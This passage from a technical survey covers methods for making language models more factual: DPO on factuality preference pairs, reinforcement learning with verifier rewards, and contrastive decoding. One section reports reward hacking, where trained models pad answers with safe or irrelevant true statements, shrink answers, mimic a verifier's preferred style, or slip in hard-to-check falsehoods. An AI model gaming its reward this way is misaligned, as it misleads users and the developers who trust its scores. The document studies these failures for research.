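*Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Bradley–Terry, a standard model of preferences, sets the probability that one answer is preferred to another to σ of the difference between their rewards. Combining this formula with the reward difference gives the DPO loss. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers generated during training.

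DPO does not specify which answer in a pair should count as better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, preferred the more accurate answer and automated the choice. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into atomic claims. They then gave each answer a truthfulness score and compared every two answers to the same prompt, preferring the one with the higher score. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, minus any ties.

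The score has two versions. The external version is FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. The internal version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the base model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of those 20 responses that fall in the largest matching group. The original answer's score is the average over its claims.

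A model might give two answers about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955. Answer A is "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello and was born in Paris." Answer B is "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello and was born in 1951." The agreement figures are invented.

| Claim | In answer | Wikipedia | Largest group of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the cello | A and B | supported | 19 (0.95) |
| Born in Paris | A | supported | 15 (0.75) |
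| Born in 1951 | B | not supported | 8 (0.40) |

A scores 1.0 externally and 0.85 internally, while B scores 0.5 and 0.675. A scores higher under both methods, so DPO raises its probability relative to B's. If B had given the correct year, the external scores would tie, but the internal scores would not change and A would still be preferred. This is because the internal method measures how consistently the model answers "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", regardless of which year the biography gave. Internal scoring therefore rewards a model for keeping to topics on which its answers are consistent, and it cannot penalize an error that the model makes consistently.

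The external method worked better on Llama-2-7B. The table shows average numbers of claims per answer.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, internal scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO, external scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the preference pairs and to grade the results, so the models might have learned to exploit its flaws. To check for this, they hired people to review answers from the older Llama-1 model. The reviewers found that DPO with external scores raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The improvement was smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Errors per biography fell from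 6.4 to 4.1, but errors per medical answer fell only from 5.5 to 5.3. The answers also became less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

Two 2024 methods built on these ideas. FLAME, by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on its own answers to factual instructions and then used DPO with separate preference pairs for factuality and for following instructions. It grew out of an experiment in which training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual than training on answers written without them. Gekhman and colleagues cite that result as support for their own finding. *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, by Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues, had the model judge whether its own claims were true and built DPO pairs from its confidence in those judgments.

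### Stale pairs and answer length

In the standard DPO procedure, the developer samples the answers before training and never replaces them. The pairs become less useful as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair influences training with a weight of

σ( β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] − β log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] )

This weight is 0.5 at the start. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 20. The weight is then σ(−3), or about 0.05, so the pair now has little effect on the model. But the model may have begun to make errors that appear in none of the pairs. If it stops giving wrong birth years and starts inventing awards, nothing in the data penalizes the invented awards. Rafailov and colleagues advise starting from the same model that produced the pairs, but this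 only ensures that the pairs match the model's answers at the start of training. A developer can also sample and score new answers from the updated model, as reinforcement learning does throughout training, but this requires another round of checking.

Length also distorts the pairs. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. A score based on factual precision ranks the short answer higher, so the model learns to give up 13 true claims to avoid 2 false ones. Min and colleagues found that biographies also tend to become less accurate towards the end, which gives short answers a further advantage. If the judge favours detail, the model instead learns to write more, including errors. Tian and colleagues did not match their pairs for length. Training with internal scores shortened the average Llama-2 biography from 17.4 claims to 13.4, so part of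 its higher precision may come from making fewer claims. Training with external scores lengthened it to 19.1 claims, so brevity cannot explain that improvement.

Matching preference pairs for length keeps a model from learning that shorter or longer answers are better. The developer pairs only answers with a similar number of claims, or trims the longer one, so that the preference depends on accuracy. Newman and colleagues applied the same principle to ordinary fine-tuning by giving every version of a training text the same number of claims. This made their comparison fair, but because they trimmed to the shortest version, all the resulting models wrote much less than before. A developer who matches lengths still has to decide how much detail an answer should contain.

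## Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards, and how models game them

Reinforcement learning avoids stale pairs because the model writes new answers at every training step and a verifier scores them immediately. But the model learns anything that raises its score, including tricks that make its answers worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model can raise a factuality score by writing vaguer, shorter or less relevant answers, and much of the recent work on these rewards is about preventing that.

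### One round of training

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, describe a typical training loop. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. They searched Google in advance for each prompt, stored up to ten web pages, and discarded prompts with fewer than three. At each training step, the model writes eight answers to each of 16 prompts. For every answer, the software picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. The verifier, a larger model called Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with the passages and returns a reward.

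The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares the eight answers to the same prompt. Each answer has an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two good answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the good answers more likely and the other answers' tokens less likely, with a cap on how much a single step can change them. If all eight rewards are equal, the group provides no signal.

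A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Training as a whole tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward. As in DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL term measures how far the model in training (π) has moved from the frozen original (π₀). This is the same goal from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, but here the reward comes from checking facts instead of from human preferences.

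### Rewarding the share of supported claims

An obvious choice of reward is factual precision. In August 2025, Xilun Chen, Ilia Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore as a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. *Only Say What You Know* gives their formula as

r = S/n + λ log(1 + S) + μ × relevance

where *n* and *S* are again the numbers of claims and of supported claims, another language model judges relevance, and λ and μ are weights. The second and third terms discourage the model from raising its precision with very short answers.

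Rewarding a proportion encourages padding. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports six, so *S/n* is 0.6. If the model adds ten safe statements, such as "Paris is in France", *S/n* rises to 16/20, or 0.8, although all four errors are still there. In general, adding a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported changes the expected share by

(p − S/n) / (n + 1)

Adding a claim therefore raises the share of supported claims whenever the new claim is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the answer, even if it isn't useful. The logarithmic term strengthens the incentive to add such claims because it grows with every supported claim, and only the relevance term counteracts this incentive.

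Chen and colleagues observed this gaming when they trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The model learned to give true but irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with trivially true general statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model rates answers to everyday instructions, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. However, their version of the reward appears to have used only the share of supported claims, without the terms for detail and relevance, so the result may exaggerate the weaknesses of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

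### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen and colleagues propose a simpler reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward):

r = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, otherwise 0

Under this rule, the answer with four errors scores 0 if the verifier detects any of them, no matter how many safe statements surround them. The verifier also checks the whole answer at once instead of each claim separately, which made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

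The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form figure is the share of claims the evidence did not support, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about rare people, places and other subjects. The short-form figure is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
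|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on factual preferences | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both factuality rewards reduced errors far more than DPO, even though Chen and colleagues had matched the DPO pairs for length. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

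Training with Binary RAR made long answers only slightly more accurate than training with VeriScore did. The hallucination rates were 29.2% with Binary RAR and 29.5% with VeriScore on WildHallucinations, and 45.8% and 51.7% on biographies. Binary RAR had a clearer advantage in short answers and on AlpacaEval. Scores on ten tests of general ability averaged 62.2 with Binary RAR, 59.6 with VeriScore and 61.6 before training.

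The biographies became much shorter but lost little correct information. On average, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 and the number of correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6, so the number of unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5.

In short answers, the model mostly replaced errors with "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of PopQA questions and from 50.0% to 28.3% of GPQA questions. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are these differences in percentage points. The share of right answers, calculated from the paper's other figures, fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

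### Why the penalty for drifting matters

"I don't know" contradicts no document, so Binary RAR always gives it a reward of 1. Even an answer with a 99% chance of being correct gets only 0.99 on average. The reward alone would therefore favour refusing every question, but the KL penalty keeps the model answering.

The formula behind DPO shows how. It makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r/β). Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the original model, while wrong answers almost disappear. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 9%, and abstains 1%. After ideal training, it would answer correctly about 99% of the time. On a harder question with 2% right answers, 90% wrong and 8% abstentions, it would abstain 80% of the time and answer correctly 20%. The model thus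 abstains mainly where it used to be wrong. Real training only approximates this result, and the method works only if the original model already says "I don't know" occasionally.

All-or-nothing rewards also favour short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one with 30 claims only 4%. With 30 claims, all eight answers to a prompt would fail about 71% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

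When Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 in one test, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. They do not name the model in this test, but their main run with Qwen3-8B used a β of 0.001 without a large drop in AlpacaEval score. β therefore probably has to be tuned separately for each model. They also stopped training whenever a model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

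They tried several other rewards, and the models found ways to exploit each of them.

| Reward | How the model raised it |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | Safe generalities, and true but irrelevant facts |
| Share of claims that the evidence does not contradict | Correct but less relevant statements |
| Factuality rating from 0 to 10 | A style that the verifier preferred |
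| Binary RAR with a weak KL penalty | Very short answers |

Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 did not solve the problem either. The reward was still sensitive to style, and general performance fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that judging the answer as a whole matters, as well as making the reward binary.

### What the verifier lets through

Binary RAR could teach a model to prefer falsehoods that are hard to check, and a stronger KL penalty does not fix this. The verifier is instructed to give an answer a reward of 1 if the documents don't contradict it, even if it contains information they lack. The documents come from a search based on an existing answer to the prompt, so they may not cover a detail that the model has just invented. An imaginary prize for an obscure chemist could therefore pass, although a wrong date for a famous battle would probably fail.

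The test results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. In the long-form tests, a claim counts as an error unless the evidence supports it, so an imaginary prize would be an error. Chen and colleagues also used different verifiers in training (Qwen3-32B) and testing (versions of GPT-4.1), which makes it less likely that the gains come from one verifier's quirks. Even so, 45.8% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were unsupported. Discarding prompts with little web evidence also removes many of the obscure subjects on which models hallucinate most.

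Chen and colleagues tested only two models, with four and eight billion weights. The smaller model improved about as much as the larger one, with its hallucination rate falling from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones. A much larger model would know more facts, but it might also be better at finding what its verifier misses.

### Penalizing errors more than abstentions

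For short questions with known answers, a developer can choose separate rewards for being right, being wrong and abstaining. TruthRL, which uses GRPO, sets them at 1, −1 and 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it is better than abstaining only when *p* exceeds 50%.

| Reward | Right | Abstains | Wrong | When answering has the higher expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
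| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | When the chance of being right exceeds 50% |

The correctness-only reward has the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a correctness-only reward with TruthRL on three sets of questions. The models received five Wikipedia passages per question, so the results reflect both how well they used evidence and what they remembered. The figures below are Llama-3-8B's averages per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's scores.

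| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to abstain if unsure | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Correctness-only reward | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The correctness-only reward almost eliminated abstention and produced the most right answers, but also 15 more wrong answers than the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL had more right answers, fewer wrong ones, and about as many abstentions.

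Zhang and colleagues designed CalibraRL because TruthRL treats all errors alike and all abstentions alike. For an attempted answer, they subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

r = ±1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, *y* is 1 or 0 accordingly, and *c* is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 earns −1.45, and one with a confidence of 0.3 earns −1.05.

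The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other answers to the same question. The algorithm uses the numbers of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability *q* that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is then 0.5 × (2*q* − 1). If one other answer is right and six are wrong, *q* is about 0.96 and the reward is 0.46. If six are right and one is wrong, the reward is −0.46.

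Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL had higher precision than TruthRL in every test. On Llama-3-8B, however, it produced about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about six fewer right ones, so the model mostly became more cautious. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was better, with wrong answers falling from 23 to 19 per 100 and right answers rising from 38 to 40. The confidence penalty also improved calibration. Across both models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31% smaller after training.

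### Rewards based on what the base model knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to raise precision without losing correct detail. Their method, KLCF, identifies what the base model can generate correctly, then rewards the model during training for generating it.

Before reinforcement learning, the base model writes eight answers to each question, and a verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist for that question. Li and colleagues also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to score the truthfulness of any claim from 0 to 1 without looking it up. During reinforcement learning, each checklist item is either consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main parts of the reward are

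recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = average score of all claims in the answer

r = ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

with further terms for general quality, format and length. True but irrelevant statements do not raise the checklist recall, since they are not on the list. They can still raise the average truthfulness score, for the same reason that they raise *S/n* in the VeriScore reward.

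Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different reward weights. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that call for long answers. In the last column, a judge model compares each trained model's answers with those of the base model.

| Reward | Precision (LongWiki) | Recall (LongWiki) | Win rate (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
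| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both (KLCF) | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

With only the truthfulness reward, the model became much more precise but left out almost half the correct information, and the judge usually preferred the base model's answers. With the combined reward, the model kept the detail but lost much of that precision. The high win rates are less impressive because they are measured against a base model, which has not been trained to answer questions.

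In another comparison, a simpler reward did nearly as well as KLCF. Li and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned model using FActScore plus a bonus for the number of claims as the reward. It reached 56.8% precision and 61.6% recall on LongWiki, compared with 59.7% and 66.3% for KLCF. KLCF's main practical advantage may be speed. It needs no searches during reinforcement learning, and after a one-time preparation of 20 hours, it scored an answer in about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

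The method cannot teach a model new facts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce the base model's mistakes. The Wikipedia check reduces this risk only for subjects that Wikipedia covers. The method excludes claims without enough evidence either way from both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data.

### Rewarding completeness in medicine

The medical model described in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) shows how a reward for thoroughness can encourage errors. Its developers score answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that each have a weight from −10 to 10. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

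r = (weights of criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of absolute weights

Subtracting the negative weights from both the points earned and the maximum possible points puts their ratio between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric might give 10 points for asking about chest pain, 5 for recommending a follow-up visit and −5 for suggesting an unsafe drug. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores (10 − (−5))/(15 − (−5)), or 0.75. A false statement that matches none of the criteria does not lower the score.

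The developers found that once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which increased the risk of hallucination. They therefore added a separate fact verifier and trained the model for reliability as well as completeness. In the verifier, one model splits each answer into atomic claims, and another searches sources such as clinical guidelines and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

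A single training step can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for later claims with the same wording or a similar meaning. This cuts searches by about 85%. But matching by meaning can confuse two claims that differ only in a drug's dose, so the system could give a dangerous error the verdict it gave a correct statement. The developers acknowledge this problem and use a separate step to reduce such noise in the reward.

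### Teaching the model to mark its doubts

*Only Say What You Know* takes a different approach, called calibration-aware generation. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often carry doubtful ones into the final answer. This method teaches the model to label each step as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable ones.

The training examples come from the model's own reasoning. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. Thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the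 rewritten answers, so this stage uses no reward. Smaller models get a second stage, distillation, in which a larger model trained the same way corrects the token probabilities in the smaller model's own output.

The paper compares the method with both RL rewards, using its own runs of each. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of long-answer prompts.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
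|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| The same, with distillation | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

Calibration-aware generation improved precision by about ten points but reduced recall somewhat. Distillation recovered about half of the lost recall. Qwen3-8B's final answers were also 63% shorter.

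The most surprising result is that Binary RAR did not raise the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies, which went from 30.7% to 29.6% in this comparison. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model. Differences in training prompts, settings or evaluation could explain the gap, but neither team was neutral, since each was comparing its own method with a rival. The large improvement reported for Binary RAR in long answers therefore needs independent confirmation.

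The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why a combined score can mislead. Binary RAR raised F1@K from 61.5 to 68.1, but precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 62.6%. The whole gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, so the model gave more correct information without reducing the proportion of errors. Calibration-aware generation raised precision to 70.4% and recall to 79.0%. However, VeriScore provided both the training labels for this method and the final scores, so part of the method's advantage may come from learning to produce text that scores well on VeriScore.

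## Decoding methods that favour factual tokens

Decoding methods change how the software chooses each token. Unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they don't change the model's weights, so a developer can apply them to a finished model without new training data.

### Less randomness late in the sentence

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

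pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

where ℓᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws at random from the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, such as 0.9.

Lee and colleagues argue that random sampling does more harm late in a sentence than early. For the same reason, they concentrated training on the endings of sentences. Suppose that after "Barack Obama was born in" a model gives 1961 a probability of 60%, 1962 15%, 1960 10% and 1963 8%. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling draws from all four and picks a wrong year about 35% of the time, even though the most likely year, 1961, is correct.

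Their remedy, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the threshold with every token:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

*t* is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the threshold's rate of decay and ω is its lower limit. The threshold returns to *p* after each full stop. With *p* = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it falls as follows.

| Position in sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
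| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

If each word is one token, Obama's birth year is the sixth token. The threshold at that position is 0.53, so 1961 is the only year that can still be sampled.

Lee and colleagues tested each part of the formula on their model with 1.3 billion weights, measuring the results by the same named-entity error rate they had used for their training changes.

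| Decoding | Error rate | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| With decay | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With decay, reset and floor | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The full factual-nucleus sampling method was nearly as accurate as greedy decoding and much less repetitive. Using a lower fixed threshold also reduces errors, but factual-nucleus sampling made fewer at the same level of diversity.

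With greedy decoding, which always selects the token the model ranks first, even the model with 530 billion parameters still had an error rate of 20.9%. In one case it attributed the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Correcting an error like this during decoding requires selecting a token that the model did not rank first.

### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding does this by comparing two predictions of the same token. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general form that covers many of these methods:

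score(w) = a × log p₊(w) − b × log p₋(w)

The preferred prediction gives token *w* the probability p₊, and a reference prediction, which is usually weaker or lacks some information, gives it p₋. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each prediction counts. A token scores well if its probability is higher under the preferred prediction than under the reference.

The software considers only tokens that the preferred prediction finds reasonably likely:

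p₊(w) ≥ α × (highest p₊ of any token)

A common value of α is 0.1. The invented example below shows why the limit matters. It uses the prompt "The capital of British Columbia is" and sets *a* and *b* to 1.

| Token | p₊ | p₋ | Score | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | yes |
| Victoria | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | yes |
| Toronto | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 | no |

Greedy decoding would choose Vancouver, the better-known city, but the contrast favours Victoria, the right answer. A softmax over the two allowed scores gives Victoria a probability of 83%. Without the limit, Toronto would score highest because the reference gives it an even lower probability than the preferred prediction does. The limit also keeps the contrast from changing easy choices, because if the preferred prediction gives one token more than about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that.

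Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Whether the result is more accurate depends on what the reference lacks.

### Large and small models

The original method, from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair. The method was designed to make text more fluent and coherent, but later researchers also tested it for factual accuracy.

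A small model may lack abilities as well as facts. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, contrasted LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With the contrast, the larger model replied "I have no comment", an option given in the prompt, to 62.7% of questions, up from 38.1%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model follows instructions better and that the contrast amplified this difference along with any difference in knowledge. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 33.8% to 28.4%.

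### Early and late layers

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) compares two predictions from the same model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces token scores. DoLa applies the same final calculation to an earlier layer to get an earlier prediction, which it subtracts from the final one. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, "Seattle", is probable at every layer, while the right one, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the upper layers, so the subtraction favours "Olympia".

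At each token, the software chooses the early layer *M* whose prediction *q* differs most from that of the last layer, *N*:

M = the layer j with the largest JSD(q_N, q_j)

score(w) = log q_N(w) − log q_M(w)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. By this measure, when LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing in the upper layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers.

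DoLa tested its decoding method on LLaMA-33B with TruthfulQA, using language models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The answer "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

| LLaMA-33B decoding | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Contrast with LLaMA-7B | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
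| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |

With DoLa, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 17 percentage points, but the share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had previously declined to answer. For instance, the model originally had no comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the graders marked as false.

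DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's informative answers that were true from 46% to 53%. It also corrected the model's date for the official signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776. But DoLa made the model worse for a user who wants fewer false statements, and calling it a factuality method obscures that.

The label fits LLaMA-7B better, because that model rarely declined to answer in the first place and its share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. The share also rose for the 13B and 65B models. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the share of questions on which the three larger models scored the right option highest changed by no more than 1.2 points.

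A change between layers is also an uncertain sign of truth. Huang points out that a token can gain probability because the model has recalled a fact, followed an instruction or become more confident in a mistake. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct falsehoods the model learned in training.

Results also depend on the choice of layer. Chuang and colleagues used validation questions to choose a range of candidate layers for each task. Upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA and lower ones on reasoning tasks. Choosing a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose the layer.

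### Using all the layers

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) found that DoLa did worse when choosing from all the layers than from only the lower half. More choice should have helped if the largest difference from the final layer identified the best layer. Their method, SLED (self logits evolution decoding), uses every early layer instead of choosing one, and it adjusts the final scores instead of replacing them.

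The method relies on an analogy with training, which raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others. For each early layer, SLED calculates how the scores would move if a given candidate were correct. It then compares that direction with the actual change from the early layer to the last one. Candidates whose predicted direction matches the actual change get more weight. Combining the layers gives each candidate a weight *m*, and its new score is

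new ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ − (η/τ) × (pᵢ − mᵢ)

where *p* is its ordinary probability and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the model gives Vancouver a probability of 0.6 and Victoria 0.3, while the layers give them weights of 0.2 and 0.7. With η at 2 and τ at 1, Vancouver's score falls by 0.8 and Victoria's rises by 0.8. Vancouver was twice as probable as Victoria and is now only 0.4 times as probable. To save computation, SLED adjusts only the most probable tokens and rules out the rest.

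A related method fits a straight line to each token's scores across the layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method improves results by up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

### With and without the supplied passage

Models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt and answer from memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the passage and combines the scores:

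new score = (1 + γ) × score with passage − γ × score without passage

where γ sets the strength of the contrast (0.5 or 1 in their experiments). "Three" gains because it becomes much more probable when the passage is present. (Methods for image descriptions use the same idea to contrast a clear image with a distorted one.)

The calculation is the same when the passage is wrong. Suppose someone asks who the NBA commissioner is today, and the passage is the old newspaper article that names David Stern. The probabilities in this example are invented.

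| Answer | With article | Without article | After contrast (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (outdated) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 94% |
| Silver (correct) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 6% |

Stern gains most because his name depends on the article, while Silver loses because the model would already give that answer without it. The method therefore amplifies whatever the passage adds, including its errors. This is useful for summarizing a document but risky for answering questions from unreliable search results.

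Shi and colleagues report their largest gains from context-aware decoding on tests that reward a model for following a passage even when it is false. In NQ-Swap, researchers replace the answer in a passage with a random name, and the model scores a point for repeating that name. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, so the model gave the false answer about four times as often. It became more faithful to the passage but less factually accurate. With the original passages, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on those questions, got slightly worse, with the larger version falling from 85.5% to 82.5%.

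Newer models gain less from correct passages. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tested the method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.

| Model | Correct passage | Passage with a planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 69.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, ordinary | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, context-aware | 71.8% | 84.7% |

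These models already made good use of correct passages, so the contrast mainly made them more likely to repeat planted answers.

One way to limit errors is to let the model abstain. Huang describes a method that combines scores from three prompts: one without a source passage, one with it, and one that tells the model to decline. The first two get more weight when the model is confident, and the third gets the rest. A confident model can still follow a false passage, because the weights measure its confidence and not the reliability of the source.

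### With and without retrieval heads

DeCoRe (decoding by contrasting retrieval heads) compares two predictions made from the same text, one of them by a version of the model that is less able to use that text. Each attention layer contains many components called heads, and those that copy details from earlier text are called retrieval heads. Gema and colleagues identify these heads by hiding a piece of information in a long document and recording which heads copy it. They then switch off the heads that score highest on this test to produce the weaker model's prediction, which serves as the reference. Activation steering, by contrast, edits the internal vectors of the model that writes the answer.

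The score has the same form as in context-aware decoding:

score(w) = (1 + γ) × log p_base(w) − γ × log p_masked(w)

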